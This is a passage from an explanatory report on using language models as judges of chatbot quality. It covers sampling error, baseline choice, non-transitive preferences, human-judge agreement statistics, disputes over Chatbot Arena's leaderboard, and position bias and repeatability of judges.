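Yorke's experiment shows that such choices can put a model on either side of 50%. GPT-4.1 repeatedly compared one fixed set of answers from GPT-4.1 mini with o3-mini's answers to the 500 hard prompts. When Yorke spaced the five labels evenly, GPT-4.1 mini scored between 52.8 and 54.0 in three runs, slightly ahead of o3-mini. An earlier run used Arena-Hard's scoring, with triple weights and a correction for style, and gave GPT-4.1 mini 48.0%. The 90% interval for that figure extended to 50.3%, so neither result establishes which model is better.

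### Sampling error

Any set of test questions is a sample of the questions people could ask, and a different sample would give a somewhat different win rate. For a win rate p measured on n questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where each verdict counts as a win or a loss. About 95% of samples give a figure within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. At a win rate of 50%, this margin is

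- 11 percentage points either way with 80 questions,
- 4.4 points with 500,
- 3.5 points with 805, and
- 1 point with about 9,600.

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions. Arena-Hard calls the judge twice per question, but this does not double the sample because both verdicts compare the same two answers.

In the Vicuna evaluation, Vicuna at least equalled ChatGPT on 45% of questions, with a margin of error from 34% to 56%. LMSYS's 80 questions were therefore too few to show whether Vicuna would do so on most questions of this kind. The result against LLaMA is much safer, since no plausible error would reduce 90% to 50%.

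AlpacaEval publishes a standard error beside each win rate. Vicuna-13B's win rate of 70.4% on 805 instructions has a published standard error of 1.6 points, which matches the formula. Guanaco-65B, another open model, ranks just above it at 71.8%. This lead of 1.4 points is smaller than either model's standard error, so the ranking does not establish which of the two is better.

Li and colleagues compared tests by the uncertainty in the models' scores. They estimated it by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples at random from the existing verdicts, recomputing every score, and seeing how much the scores vary. They then counted how many pairs among 20 leading models had 95% confidence intervals that did not overlap. This was true of 87.4% of the 190 pairs on Arena-Hard, 83.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and only 22.6% on MT-Bench. MT-Bench has far fewer questions, and many had become too easy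 for the best models.

These margins account only for the choice of questions. They would be the same even if the judge were strongly biased, and they do not fully account for verdicts that vary between runs. When Yorke scored three runs with the same setup against Arena-Hard's published results for 27 other models, GPT-4.1 mini came 11th, 7th and 11th. Its score moved by only about a point, but several other models were within two points of it.

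### A strong baseline is a poor one

The choice of baseline affects how well a test can distinguish the models it ranks. Test developers often choose a very strong model, as a standard to aim for, or a weak one, as a floor. Don-Yehiya and colleagues, who call the baseline an anchor, tried 22 models as baselines on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0. Five open models judged every possible pair of the 22, giving 866,250 verdicts. The researchers could then compare the ranking produced with each baseline to the ranking based on all pairs.

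With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a model of middling strength among the 22 compared. The ranking based on it ordered only 5 of the 231 pairs of models differently from the full ranking. The worst baseline was o3, the strongest model, with 21 pairs ordered differently. The lowest-ranked models also made poor baselines.

o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and a prompt on which two models both lose to the baseline does not help to rank them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models when their verdicts against the baseline differ. With o3 as the baseline, 45% of comparisons were informative, compared with 61% for o3-mini, the highest share among the 22 baselines. Arena-Hard's choice of o3-mini as the baseline for its hard prompts therefore looks sound for this set of models, but a mid-ranked model does not keep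 that position as newer models are added.

Uninformative prompts also increase the number of prompts needed. If one model does better than another on 55% of the prompts that separate them, a researcher needs 617 informative prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That means 1,012 prompts in all with the best baseline and 1,372 with o3, but Arena-Hard v2.0 has only 750. Counting the size of each win reduces the requirement to about 930 for an average baseline, which is still more than the benchmark has. The test therefore mostly can't detect small differences in the middle of such a leaderboard.

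### When preferences form a circle

Ranking models through a baseline, or with Bradley–Terry strengths, relies on preferences being transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C. Preferences are non-transitive when they break this rule, most obviously when C beats A, as in rock, paper, scissors. The 2026 study *Can LLMs Rank?* traces the problem to Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician who studied majority voting.

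A judge can go in a circle without being careless. Suppose it picks whichever answer is better on at least two of three criteria, and the answers rank as follows:

- accuracy: A, B, C
- detail: B, C, A
- clarity: C, A, B.

A judge can prefer chatbot A to B for accuracy and clarity, B to C for accuracy and detail, and C to A for detail and clarity. Most judging prompts list several criteria without saying how to weigh them, so the instructions allow this cycle.

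Xu and colleagues looked for non-transitive preferences in AlpacaEval, using 20 models and all 805 instructions, with GPT-4 Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as judges. For each pair of answers, they called the judge twice with the answers in each order and averaged the four preferences into a number between 0 and 1, treating anything from 0.475 to 0.525 as a tie. They counted three answers as non-transitive if the preferences among them did not fit any consistent order. This includes circles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and milder cases in which A beats B and B beats C but A only ties with C.

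When GPT-4 Turbo judged three models of clearly different quality, its verdicts were non-transitive for 4.0% of the instructions. With three models of similar quality, this rose to 8.4%, or 68 instructions. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was between 21% and 23% in both cases. Most of these non-transitive results involved ties. When the researchers removed the band for ties and counted every preference as a win or a loss, GPT-4 Turbo's rate for the three similar models fell to 2.9%, or 23 instructions, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's rates fell to 2% or less. Cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A are therefore rare, even with a weak judge.

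Much of the inconsistency seems to come from position bias. For the three similar models, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the same answers in both orders, for all three pairs, on 217 instructions, and only one of these was non-transitive. The other 67 non-transitive cases came from the 588 instructions on which the order changed at least one preference. Xu and colleagues conclude that the judge's reasoning is also to blame, but for these three models that claim has little support, since it depends on one instruction. Position bias may not explain all of the other 67 cases, though, because a judge is more likely to be steady when the answers differ clearly in quality, which would also prevent non-transitive preferences.

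Having the judge reason before deciding made its preferences more consistent when the order of the answers was swapped, but raised the number of instructions with non-transitive preferences from 68 to 153. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* reports the same pattern with other judges, even though reasoning made their verdicts more accurate. A judge that writes a separate argument for each pair may emphasise detail in one and clarity in the next.

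The most important question for rankings is whether circles survive averaging over hundreds of instructions. In Xu and colleagues' full results, no three of the 20 models formed a circle. One did appear when the researchers kept only one randomly chosen call per comparison. Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen.

The averages were still not perfectly consistent. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o split their comparisons evenly, so they should have had the same win rate against Claude 3 Opus, but GPT-4o won 68% and GPT-4 Turbo won 72%. A gap of four points on 805 instructions could easily be sampling error. When the researchers ranked all 20 models using each one in turn as the baseline, only four kept the same position throughout. On average, two of these rankings agreed on 61% of positions.

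A transitive judge could also produce this instability, which Xu and colleagues attribute to non-transitive judging. For example, one chatbot might always give average answers, while another gives excellent answers half the time and terrible ones the other half. The erratic chatbot would win half its comparisons against either a weak or a strong baseline, while the steady one would win every comparison against the weak baseline and none against the strong one. Changing the baseline would therefore reverse their ranking, even though the judge's preferences are transitive.

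As a remedy, Xu and colleagues propose a round-robin tournament, which works in either case. Every model is compared with every other model, and the Bradley–Terry method turns the results into ratings. This brought their ranking slightly closer to Chatbot Arena's. With both methods corrected for answer length, AlpacaEval ordered 17 of the 190 model pairs differently from Chatbot Arena, while the tournament ordered 13 differently but needed ten times as many comparisons.

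To run fewer matches, the team also tried a method based on Swiss chess tournaments, in which players meet opponents with similar results. A new model first faces a randomly chosen opponent, receives a provisional rating, and then repeatedly faces the model whose rating is closest to its own. A model joining a list of 20 faces five opponents instead of all 20, and the resulting rankings were almost as close to Chatbot Arena's as those from the full tournament.

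Don-Yehiya and colleagues accept that individual judgments can be non-transitive, but they expect most of the effect to average out over a full test and prefer a single, well-chosen baseline for long leaderboards. For up to three models, they recommend comparing every pair, which takes no more comparisons than using an outside baseline. To test whether a new model matches a particular rival, they advise using one of the two as the baseline and drawing no conclusions about other pairs. This applies to parity claims, and judging the two models' answers side by side doesn't require transitivity.

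## Agreement between judges and people

A claim that a model judge agrees with people can mean that it picks the same winner as a person who reads the same two answers, or that it does so more often than chance. It can also mean that the judge ranks a list of chatbots in the same order as a large crowd of voters, whatever it decides about any single pair. A judge can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. The best-known figure in the field, GPT-4's agreement of more than 80% with human raters in 2023, covers only single pairs.

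### Agreement on single pairs

Agreement is the share of pairs on which two judges, human or model, give the same verdict. To measure it, Zheng and colleagues collected answers to the 80 MT-Bench questions from the base model LLaMA-13B, two imitation models built on it (Alpaca-13B and Vicuna-13B) and three commercial systems (Claude-v1, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4). The 58 raters each judged at least 20 two-turn questions without knowing which models had written the answers, and cast about 3,000 votes in total. They could skip up to five questions when unsure, and could see a reference solution for some questions, such as those in mathematics. GPT-4 judged the same pairs of answers twice, once in each order.

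The researchers calculated agreement in two ways. The first includes every vote and treats a tie as a third possible verdict, so random guessing would produce agreement a third of the time. Inconsistent verdicts by GPT-4 count as ties. The second includes only the votes on which both judges chose a winner, so random guessing would produce agreement half the time.

| Judges compared | First turn, with ties | First turn, without ties | Second turn, with ties | Second turn, without ties |
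|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% | 66% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% | 67% | 82% |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. When ties were excluded, GPT-4's agreement rate was three or four points higher on each turn, a difference small enough to be sampling error.

The number of votes behind each percentage shows what the higher figures leave out. On first turns, Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdict with a person's 1,343 times, and both chose a winner in 859 of these comparisons. Combining the counts with the percentages gives this approximate breakdown:

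| Outcome on first turns | GPT-4 and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 54% | 54% |
| Both called a tie | 12% | 9% |
| One called a tie, the other chose a winner | 24% | 24% |
| Opposite winners | 10% | 13% |

GPT-4 and a person chose opposite winners in only about one comparison in ten. They disagreed much more often about whether there was a winner, and the 85% figure excludes those disagreements.

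Leaving out ties also makes inconsistent judges look better than they are. In a second test, Zheng and colleagues compared the judgments of three models with 3,000 votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena.

| Judge | Agreement with visitors, with ties | Without ties | Share of comparisons left without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 51% |
| Claude-v1 | 53% | 84% | 48% |

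When ties are excluded, the three judges agree with people at similar rates. But GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 changed their verdicts more often when the answers swapped places, so more of their verdicts counted as ties and were excluded. Even Vicuna-13B, which had been almost useless as a judge, reached 85.5% agreement without ties after training on 20,000 Arena votes, but only 56.8% with ties included. An agreement figure that excludes ties should therefore be reported with the share of pairs on which the judge reached a decision.

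A judge that sides with the majority can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, so comparing the two rates can also make people look like worse judges than they are. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people.

Zheng and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with the majority vote on each question. On first turns without ties, GPT-4 agreed with the majority 85% of the time, while individual raters agreed with it 90% of the time. The comparison is not entirely fair to GPT-4, because each rater's own vote counted towards the majority. The pairs of answers averaged fewer than two votes each, so many of these majorities were one person's opinion. That may be why GPT-4 agreed no more often with the majority than with a single rater. The researchers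 write that GPT-4's judgments "closely align with the majority of humans", but the study had too few votes per question to show this.

Some of the disagreements may have been oversights by the raters. When a rater's vote differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the rater GPT-4's explanation and asked whether it was reasonable. Raters said it was in 75% of cases, and in 34% they were willing to change their vote. One question asked for headlines about bio-energy that handled its ethical dilemmas carefully. GPT-4 pointed out that one assistant's headlines did not address ethics, which a hurried reader could easily miss.

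However, the experiment can't distinguish raters who noticed a real mistake from raters who were persuaded by a fluent argument. GPT-4 had written equally plausible explanations for opposite verdicts on the two answers about business etiquette in Japan. It would have helped to have a control group in which raters who agreed with GPT-4 read an argument for the other answer. If a third of them had also changed their votes, the 34% would be stronger evidence that arguments persuade raters than that GPT-4 judges well.

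Agreement also depended heavily on which models GPT-4 was comparing. With ties excluded, it rose from about 70% for models with similar win rates to nearly 100% for models with very different ones. High agreement on an unequal pair requires little skill, because if people prefer one model's answers 95% of the time, a rule that always picks that model will agree with them 95% of the time. The overall figure of 85% averages over 15 pairs of models, including some as unequal as GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B. The 70% figure is more relevant to claims that two models are about equally good.

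### Correcting for chance

Two judges who toss coins to choose a winner will agree on half of all pairs, so 50% agreement between judges who never call a tie is worth nothing. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each judge kept its label frequencies but assigned the labels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. With two equally likely winners and no ties, p_e is 0.5, so 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.35/0.5, or 0.70. If a tie is a third, equally likely verdict, p_e is one third, and GPT-4's 66% agreement gives a kappa of 0.49.

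*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest study of judges to report kappa. In March and April 2026, the researchers ran 21 judges from nine developers, ranging from GPT-4o and Mixtral, both released in 2024, to models then among the newest, such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judges made about 541,000 judgments on three sets of questions, one of which consisted of 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons with verdicts by human raters. The researchers set the temperature to 0 and, where the developer allowed it, turned off or limited reasoning in models that normally reason at length before answering.

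On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with people in 79% to 85% of cases, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. The last column of this table shows what kappa would be for six of the judges if it differed from the agreement rate only by correcting for chance, and if either answer were equally likely to win.

| Judge | Agreement | Reported kappa | Kappa expected from the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 | 0.70 |
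| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.8% | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Norman and colleagues call the gap between agreement and kappa "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance. They write that when three labels are equally common, so that chance agreement is about one third, agreement of 80% to 85% corresponds to a kappa near 0.48. But the kappa formula gives 0.78 for 85% agreement. A kappa of 0.48 would require agreement of about 65%, which is almost exactly what Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 when they included ties.

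The two measures in the 2026 study treat ties differently. The agreement percentages leave out every pair that the human raters called a tie, while the kappas appear to cover all three labels. For example, suppose people call 20 of 100 pairs a tie, roughly the rate among MT-Bench's raters, and split the other 80 evenly between the first and second answer. If a judge that never calls a tie picks the same winner as the people on 68 of those 80 pairs, its agreement is 85%, but its kappa across all three labels is about 0.47.

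- With the human ties left out, agreement is 68/80, or 85%, and kappa is 0.70.
- With all 100 pairs included, agreement is 68%. The judge uses each of its two labels half the time and people use each of theirs 40% of the time, so p_e is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.40. Kappa is 0.28/0.60, or 0.47.

The judge's choices are the same in both calculations. Correcting for chance lowers its score from 0.85 to 0.70, and including ties lowers it further to 0.47.

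The study's results on another test, RewardBench, support this explanation. Each RewardBench pair has one answer marked as better, so the labels include no ties. GPT-5.4 agreed with these labels on 94.0% of pairs, which should give a kappa of 0.88 if the only correction is for chance. Norman and colleagues report 0.879. For the same judge, the simple formula works on RewardBench but fails on MT-Bench, which has ties.

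Norman and colleagues are right that 85% agreement sounds better than it is, and their advice to report kappa beside it is sensible. A kappa near 0.48 mostly reflects disagreement between judges and people about which answers are too close to separate, and does not mean that the judges choose winners only slightly better than chance. This disagreement is a serious weakness when the question is whether two chatbots are about equally good, because a finding of parity may depend on how many close pairs the judge calls ties.

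A judge's kappa should also be compared with the kappa between human raters. Zheng and colleagues' raters agreed with each other on 63% of first turns and 67% of second turns with ties included. If chance agreement is one third, their kappas were about 0.45 and 0.5, so most of the 21 model judges did about as well on MT-Bench as a second person would. The raters' inconsistency limits how closely any judge can agree with them. This probably explains why GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, released over almost two years, have such similar kappas (0.45, 0.45 and 0.46), though the same study found large differences between them on questions with a correct answer. MT-Bench votes can therefore no longer show which of the best judges is better.

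Not every model reaches this level on every task. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 answers on a 100-point scale. Nine people scored the same answers. The people's scores had an average correlation of 0.97 with each other (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship), but the judges' scores had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34 with the human average. All the answers came from a version of GPT-2, a very weak model from 2019, so there were no easy contrasts between strong and weak chatbots to raise the judges' correlations. The test used grades instead of pairs, which makes it hard to compare with MT-Bench, but it shows that a judge should be checked on the kind of answers it will assess.

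### Agreement on rankings

A judge that agrees with people on more pairs does not always rank chatbots better, because mistakes can cancel out. Suppose people prefer chatbot X's answer to chatbot Y's on 55 of 100 questions. One judge disagrees with people 30% of the time, whichever chatbot they prefer. On average, it gives X 38.5 of its own 55 wins and 13.5 of Y's 45, or 52 in all, so X still comes first. A second judge disagrees with people on only ten questions, but all ten mistakes favour Y, perhaps because Y writes longer answers. X then has 45 wins and comes second.

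The first judge agrees with people on only 70% of questions but ranks the systems correctly, while the second agrees on 90% and gets the ranking wrong. This is because the direction of a judge's mistakes affects a ranking more than their number does. Adding more questions would make the first judge's ranking more reliable but would not improve the second's.

Researchers have mostly used Chatbot Arena's human ranking to check a judge's ranking. The site, now called Arena, has no fixed questions. Visitors compare two anonymous replies and vote for one of them, a tie, or "both bad", and they learn the models' names only after voting. In 2023 visitors needed no account and were not paid. Chatbot Arena collected about 30,000 votes in its first month, and Gao and colleagues put the total at over 1.5 million, covering more than 100 models, by the time of their study.

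The usual measure of how closely two rankings match is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. For each of n models, take the difference d between its positions in the two rankings. Then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Spearman's ρ is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exactly reversed ones. If two rankings of five models differ only in swapping the top two, the squared rank differences add up to 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Kendall's tau, another common measure, is the share of model pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Five models make ten pairs, and the swap reverses one of them, so tau is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8.

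Gao and colleagues tested how well automatic methods reproduce Chatbot Arena's ranking of 18 models. They used 12 models as judges, with the prompts from either AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard. The table shows Spearman correlations for six of the judges, which compared every pair of models and always had to choose a winner.

| Judge | AlpacaEval prompts | Arena-Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.91 | 0.94 |
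| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Llama-2-7B | −0.13 | 0.28 |

The best judges came close to the Arena ranking, and one of them was an open model. The weaker judges did much worse, although GPT-3.5 had looked almost as good as GPT-4 when Zheng and colleagues excluded ties in 2023. The highest correlation in the main results, 0.96, came from GPT-4o grading each Arena-Hard answer separately, with the grades averaged. Tau for this ranking was 0.87, so about 10 of the 153 pairs formed by the 18 models were in the wrong order. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation on the AlpacaEval prompts was only slightly lower, at 0.91, but 17 pairs were in the wrong order.

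Arena-Hard's prompts came from Chatbot Arena's visitors, so unsurprisingly they usually reproduce its ranking better than AlpacaEval's do. Gao and colleagues' results include exceptions, although they say there were none. When Llama-3.1-70B graded answers separately and the researchers converted the grades into wins and losses, the correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking was 0.88 for AlpacaEval's prompts and 0.72 for Arena-Hard's. They also found that the five-label scale in Arena-Hard's judging prompt usually gave a worse ranking than a plain choice of winner. When GPT-4o judged answers to AlpacaEval's prompts, the scale lowered the correlation from 0.88 to 0.66.

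These high correlations are due in large part to the variety of models in the list. When some models are far better than others, even a mediocre judge will rank most pairs correctly. Gao and colleagues therefore recalculated tau using only pairs of models with similar Arena ratings. They excluded pairs whose 95% confidence intervals overlapped, so that human votes clearly separated the two models in every remaining pair.

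Almost every method agreed much less with human rankings when the models' ratings were closer. With AlpacaEval's prompts and GPT-4o as the judge, tau dropped by 0.25 when the researchers kept only pairs whose ratings were within about 40 points of each other. Under the Elo formula, a 40-point lead means an expected win rate of 56%. If tau drops from 0.75 to 0.50, for example, the share of pairs in the right order falls from about 87% to 75%, where coin tosses would get 50%. An automatic benchmark can therefore have a correlation above 0.9 with human rankings and still be a poor guide to which of two similar models people prefer. Developers often use such benchmarks for this purpose when they compare versions of one model.

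Gao and colleagues also asked whether the judges that agree best with people on single pairs of answers produce the best rankings. Using human verdicts from the AlpacaFarm dataset, they ordered the judges by how often each picked the same answer as the human raters, and again by how well its ranking of the chatbots matched the human ranking. The two orders differed substantially, even though both used the same questions, answers and votes. A developer choosing a judge for a leaderboard should therefore test it on rankings rather than rely on its agreement percentage.

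### How good a yardstick is Chatbot Arena?

All these correlations use Chatbot Arena's ranking as the ground truth. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed criticism of that ranking. It covers about two million of the Arena's comparisons, involving 243 models from 42 developers. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which has entered its own models on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say the study began when one of those models seemed to appear in unusually few comparisons. Their co-authors come from the Allen Institute for AI and from universities including Princeton, Stanford and MIT.

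Their main complaint is about private testing. The site let developers enter unreleased models under false names, collect votes and then decide which version to release. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such versions from Meta in the period before it released its Llama 4 models. A developer who tests many versions and publishes only the best score will tend to publish a score raised by luck. Singh and colleagues also point out that the version on the leaderboard was not guaranteed to be the one the public could use.

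LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer, including Cohere, could test as many versions as the site had room for. Cohere had tested nine in 2025. LMArena also argued that new votes soon correct lucky scores. By its calculation, picking the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes raises a rating by only about 11 points.

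That estimate is plausible. A rating based on 3,000 votes between evenly matched models has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest of 50 equally good versions will on average be rated about 14 points too high, or a little over two standard errors. An 11-point advantage raises the expected win rate from 50% to 51.6%, which is enough to change the order near the top of a crowded leaderboard but not to make a poor model look like a good one.

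Besides having more chances to get lucky, a developer who tests 27 versions learns what the site's visitors like and can release the version that suits them best. LMArena considers this a benefit, because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues see it as fitting a model to one website. Both could be right about the same model, because the votes measure which version those visitors prefer, not whether it is better at anything else. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) puts this more harshly, arguing that such leaderboards measure "the persuasiveness of outputs to typical users on typical queries".

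The two sides also disagree about who received the data. Every comparison gives the developers of the two models a real user's question, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and gave the share of open models as 40.9%. The figures differ largely because Singh and colleagues use "open-source" only for models whose developers publish more than the weights. They put the share of these at 8.9%, and adding the 29.7% for other downloadable models gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. Neither side disputes that a few large companies received much of the data. LMArena says this is because it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

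Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of text to test whether Chatbot Arena data helps. When they raised its share from zero to 70%, the win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that Arena-Hard uses fixed prompts and a model judge, so we can't be certain that the result applies to human votes. That objection is fair, but Arena-Hard still has a problem. Because its prompts come from the same source as Chatbot Arena's, its ranking closely follows Chatbot Arena's, but a developer with plenty of Arena data can also prepare for it.

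Singh and colleagues also found that the site had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models but officially listed only 47 as retired. Of the unlisted removals, 64% were open models. Removing models can distort the ratings because the Bradley–Terry method assumes that a model's strength stays the same across all its comparisons. If visitors ask harder questions after a model is removed, its rating still reflects the easier ones, and it is no longer matched against the newer models it is ranked with. Open models are affected more often, so the ranking is least reliable for comparing open and commercial systems, which is the comparison that parity claims rely on.

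LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly. It also said that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 votes had come in after the release. It did not accept the first recommendation by Singh and colleagues, that every score should stay public once testing has begun, and said it would continue to publish results only for models the public can use.

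The leaderboard has since become a large business, which investors valued at $3.1 billion in October 2026, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Its income comes from a paid evaluation service, which was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year by June, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. The service uses visitors' feedback to produce analyses, which it sells to AI developers and other businesses, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 explains in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

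Arena now sells services to some of the companies whose models it ranks, much as companies pay credit-rating agencies to rate their debt, though it presents itself as the neutral third party the world needs to test AI. This gives it a reason to keep large developers happy, but also to protect its reputation for fairness, since its rankings would have little value without it. The funding reports contain no evidence that it has favoured a customer. Outsiders could check more easily if it published the results of all private tests, as Singh and colleagues recommended before it had paying customers on this scale.

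## Answer order and repeatability

When a judge picks a different winner after two answers swap places, at least one of its verdicts must be wrong, so researchers can detect this error without human raters. They can also give a judge the same prompt twice to see whether its verdict changes. Both checks matter most when two chatbots are close in quality, because a few unstable verdicts can then decide which one looks better.

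Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour the answer in one position, first or second, regardless of its content. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the answers swap places. Test-retest reliability is how often a judge repeats its verdict when given the same prompt again. A judge can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

| Judge | Repeats itself | Flip rate | Verdicts for the first answer |
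|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first answer | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the longer answer | 100% | 0% | 50% |

A judge can pass tests of answer order and repeatability without assessing the quality of the answers. One that always picks the first answer is perfectly repeatable, but its verdicts are worthless. A coin flip has no position bias because it picks each position equally often. A judge that always picks the longer answer passes both tests.

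### Two answers from the same model

To measure position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 first-turn MT-Bench questions twice, with enough randomness to produce two similar but not identical answers. Three judges then compared each pair in both orders.

| Judge | Consistent | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
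| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

The remaining replies were in the wrong format. This test is hard because the two answers differ only by chance, and even people sometimes can't tell which is better. A slight bias towards one position is then enough to decide the verdict. The judges called a tie when the two answers were identical word for word, but small differences in wording often led them to pick one.

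GPT-4 was much more consistent when the answers differed clearly. It gave consistent verdicts on 98.8% of questions when comparing GPT-3.5 with the base model LLaMA-13B, 73.8% with Vicuna-13B, and 67.5% with Claude-v1. The last figure is only slightly above the 65% for two answers from the same model, so that harder test is a fair guide to how consistently GPT-4 judges closely matched models.

The share of consistent verdicts also varied by subject. It was 86% in mathematics and coding, but only 42% in writing and 36% in the humanities. Zheng and colleagues warn that the more consistent verdicts on mathematics and coding are still often wrong.

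### Vicuna against ChatGPT in both orders

The order of the answers alone could change the apparent result of the Vicuna evaluation, a well-known chatbot comparison from 2023. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) took its 80 questions and scoring prompt and ran each comparison in both orders, first with GPT-4 as the judge and then with ChatGPT.

| Judge | Vicuna's rival | Vicuna's win rate when shown first | When shown second | Verdicts that changed |
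|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 5.0% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 52.5% |

With GPT-4 as the judge, Vicuna won just over half of the questions when its answer came first and less than a quarter when it came second. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna could appear far worse or far better than its opponent, depending on the order. The prompt included an instruction not to let the order affect the judgment.

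Swapping the order of the answers changed only four of GPT-4's 80 verdicts on Vicuna and Alpaca, because Vicuna's answers were clearly better. The changes cancelled out, leaving Vicuna's win rate at 92.5%, so an unchanged win rate does not show that individual verdicts are stable. Wang and colleagues also found that GPT-4's verdicts changed often when its scores for the two answers were within a point of each other, and rarely when they were three or more points apart.

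### The favoured position can change

GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in both studies, favoured the first answer in Zheng and colleagues' test and the second in Wang and colleagues'. Zheng and colleagues' prompt asked for an explanation and then a choice, while the Vicuna prompt, which Wang and colleagues used, asked for two scores and then an explanation. When Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT explain before scoring and combined three such runs, the share of verdicts that changed with answer order fell from 82.5% to 35%.

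The layout of the prompt can reverse the bias. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models write summaries of similar length for 200 *Guardian* science articles. Four judges then compared the summaries in pairs, with the article sometimes above them and sometimes below. When the judges had to pick a winner, they changed their verdicts on 24% to 53% of pairs after the summaries swapped places.

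With the article at the top, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked whichever summary came first on 52% of pairs and whichever came second on 1%. With the article at the bottom, it picked the first on 7% and the second on 26%. Judges favoured the summary next to the article in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, including both with DeepSeek-V3.1. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on position when they have trouble telling which answer is better.

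A judge's position bias also depends on the task. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, on another set of news summaries. Its verdict depended on order in 908 comparisons. In 794 of these it chose the second summary in both orders, and in only one did it choose the first in both. On MT-Bench, the same model's position bias was near the middle of the range that Norman and colleagues found across 21 judges. Developers therefore can't use a single published figure for a judge's position bias to correct its verdicts on every task.

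### Judges in 2026

Norman and colleagues measured position bias on MT-Bench for all 21 of their judges, and flip rates and repeatability for 17 of them. Position bias scores ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was not one of the 17 judges. The table shows six of those 17.

| Judge | Position bias | Flip rate | Matches its own majority verdict |
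|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 97.9% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 94.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 98.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 96.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 99.4% |
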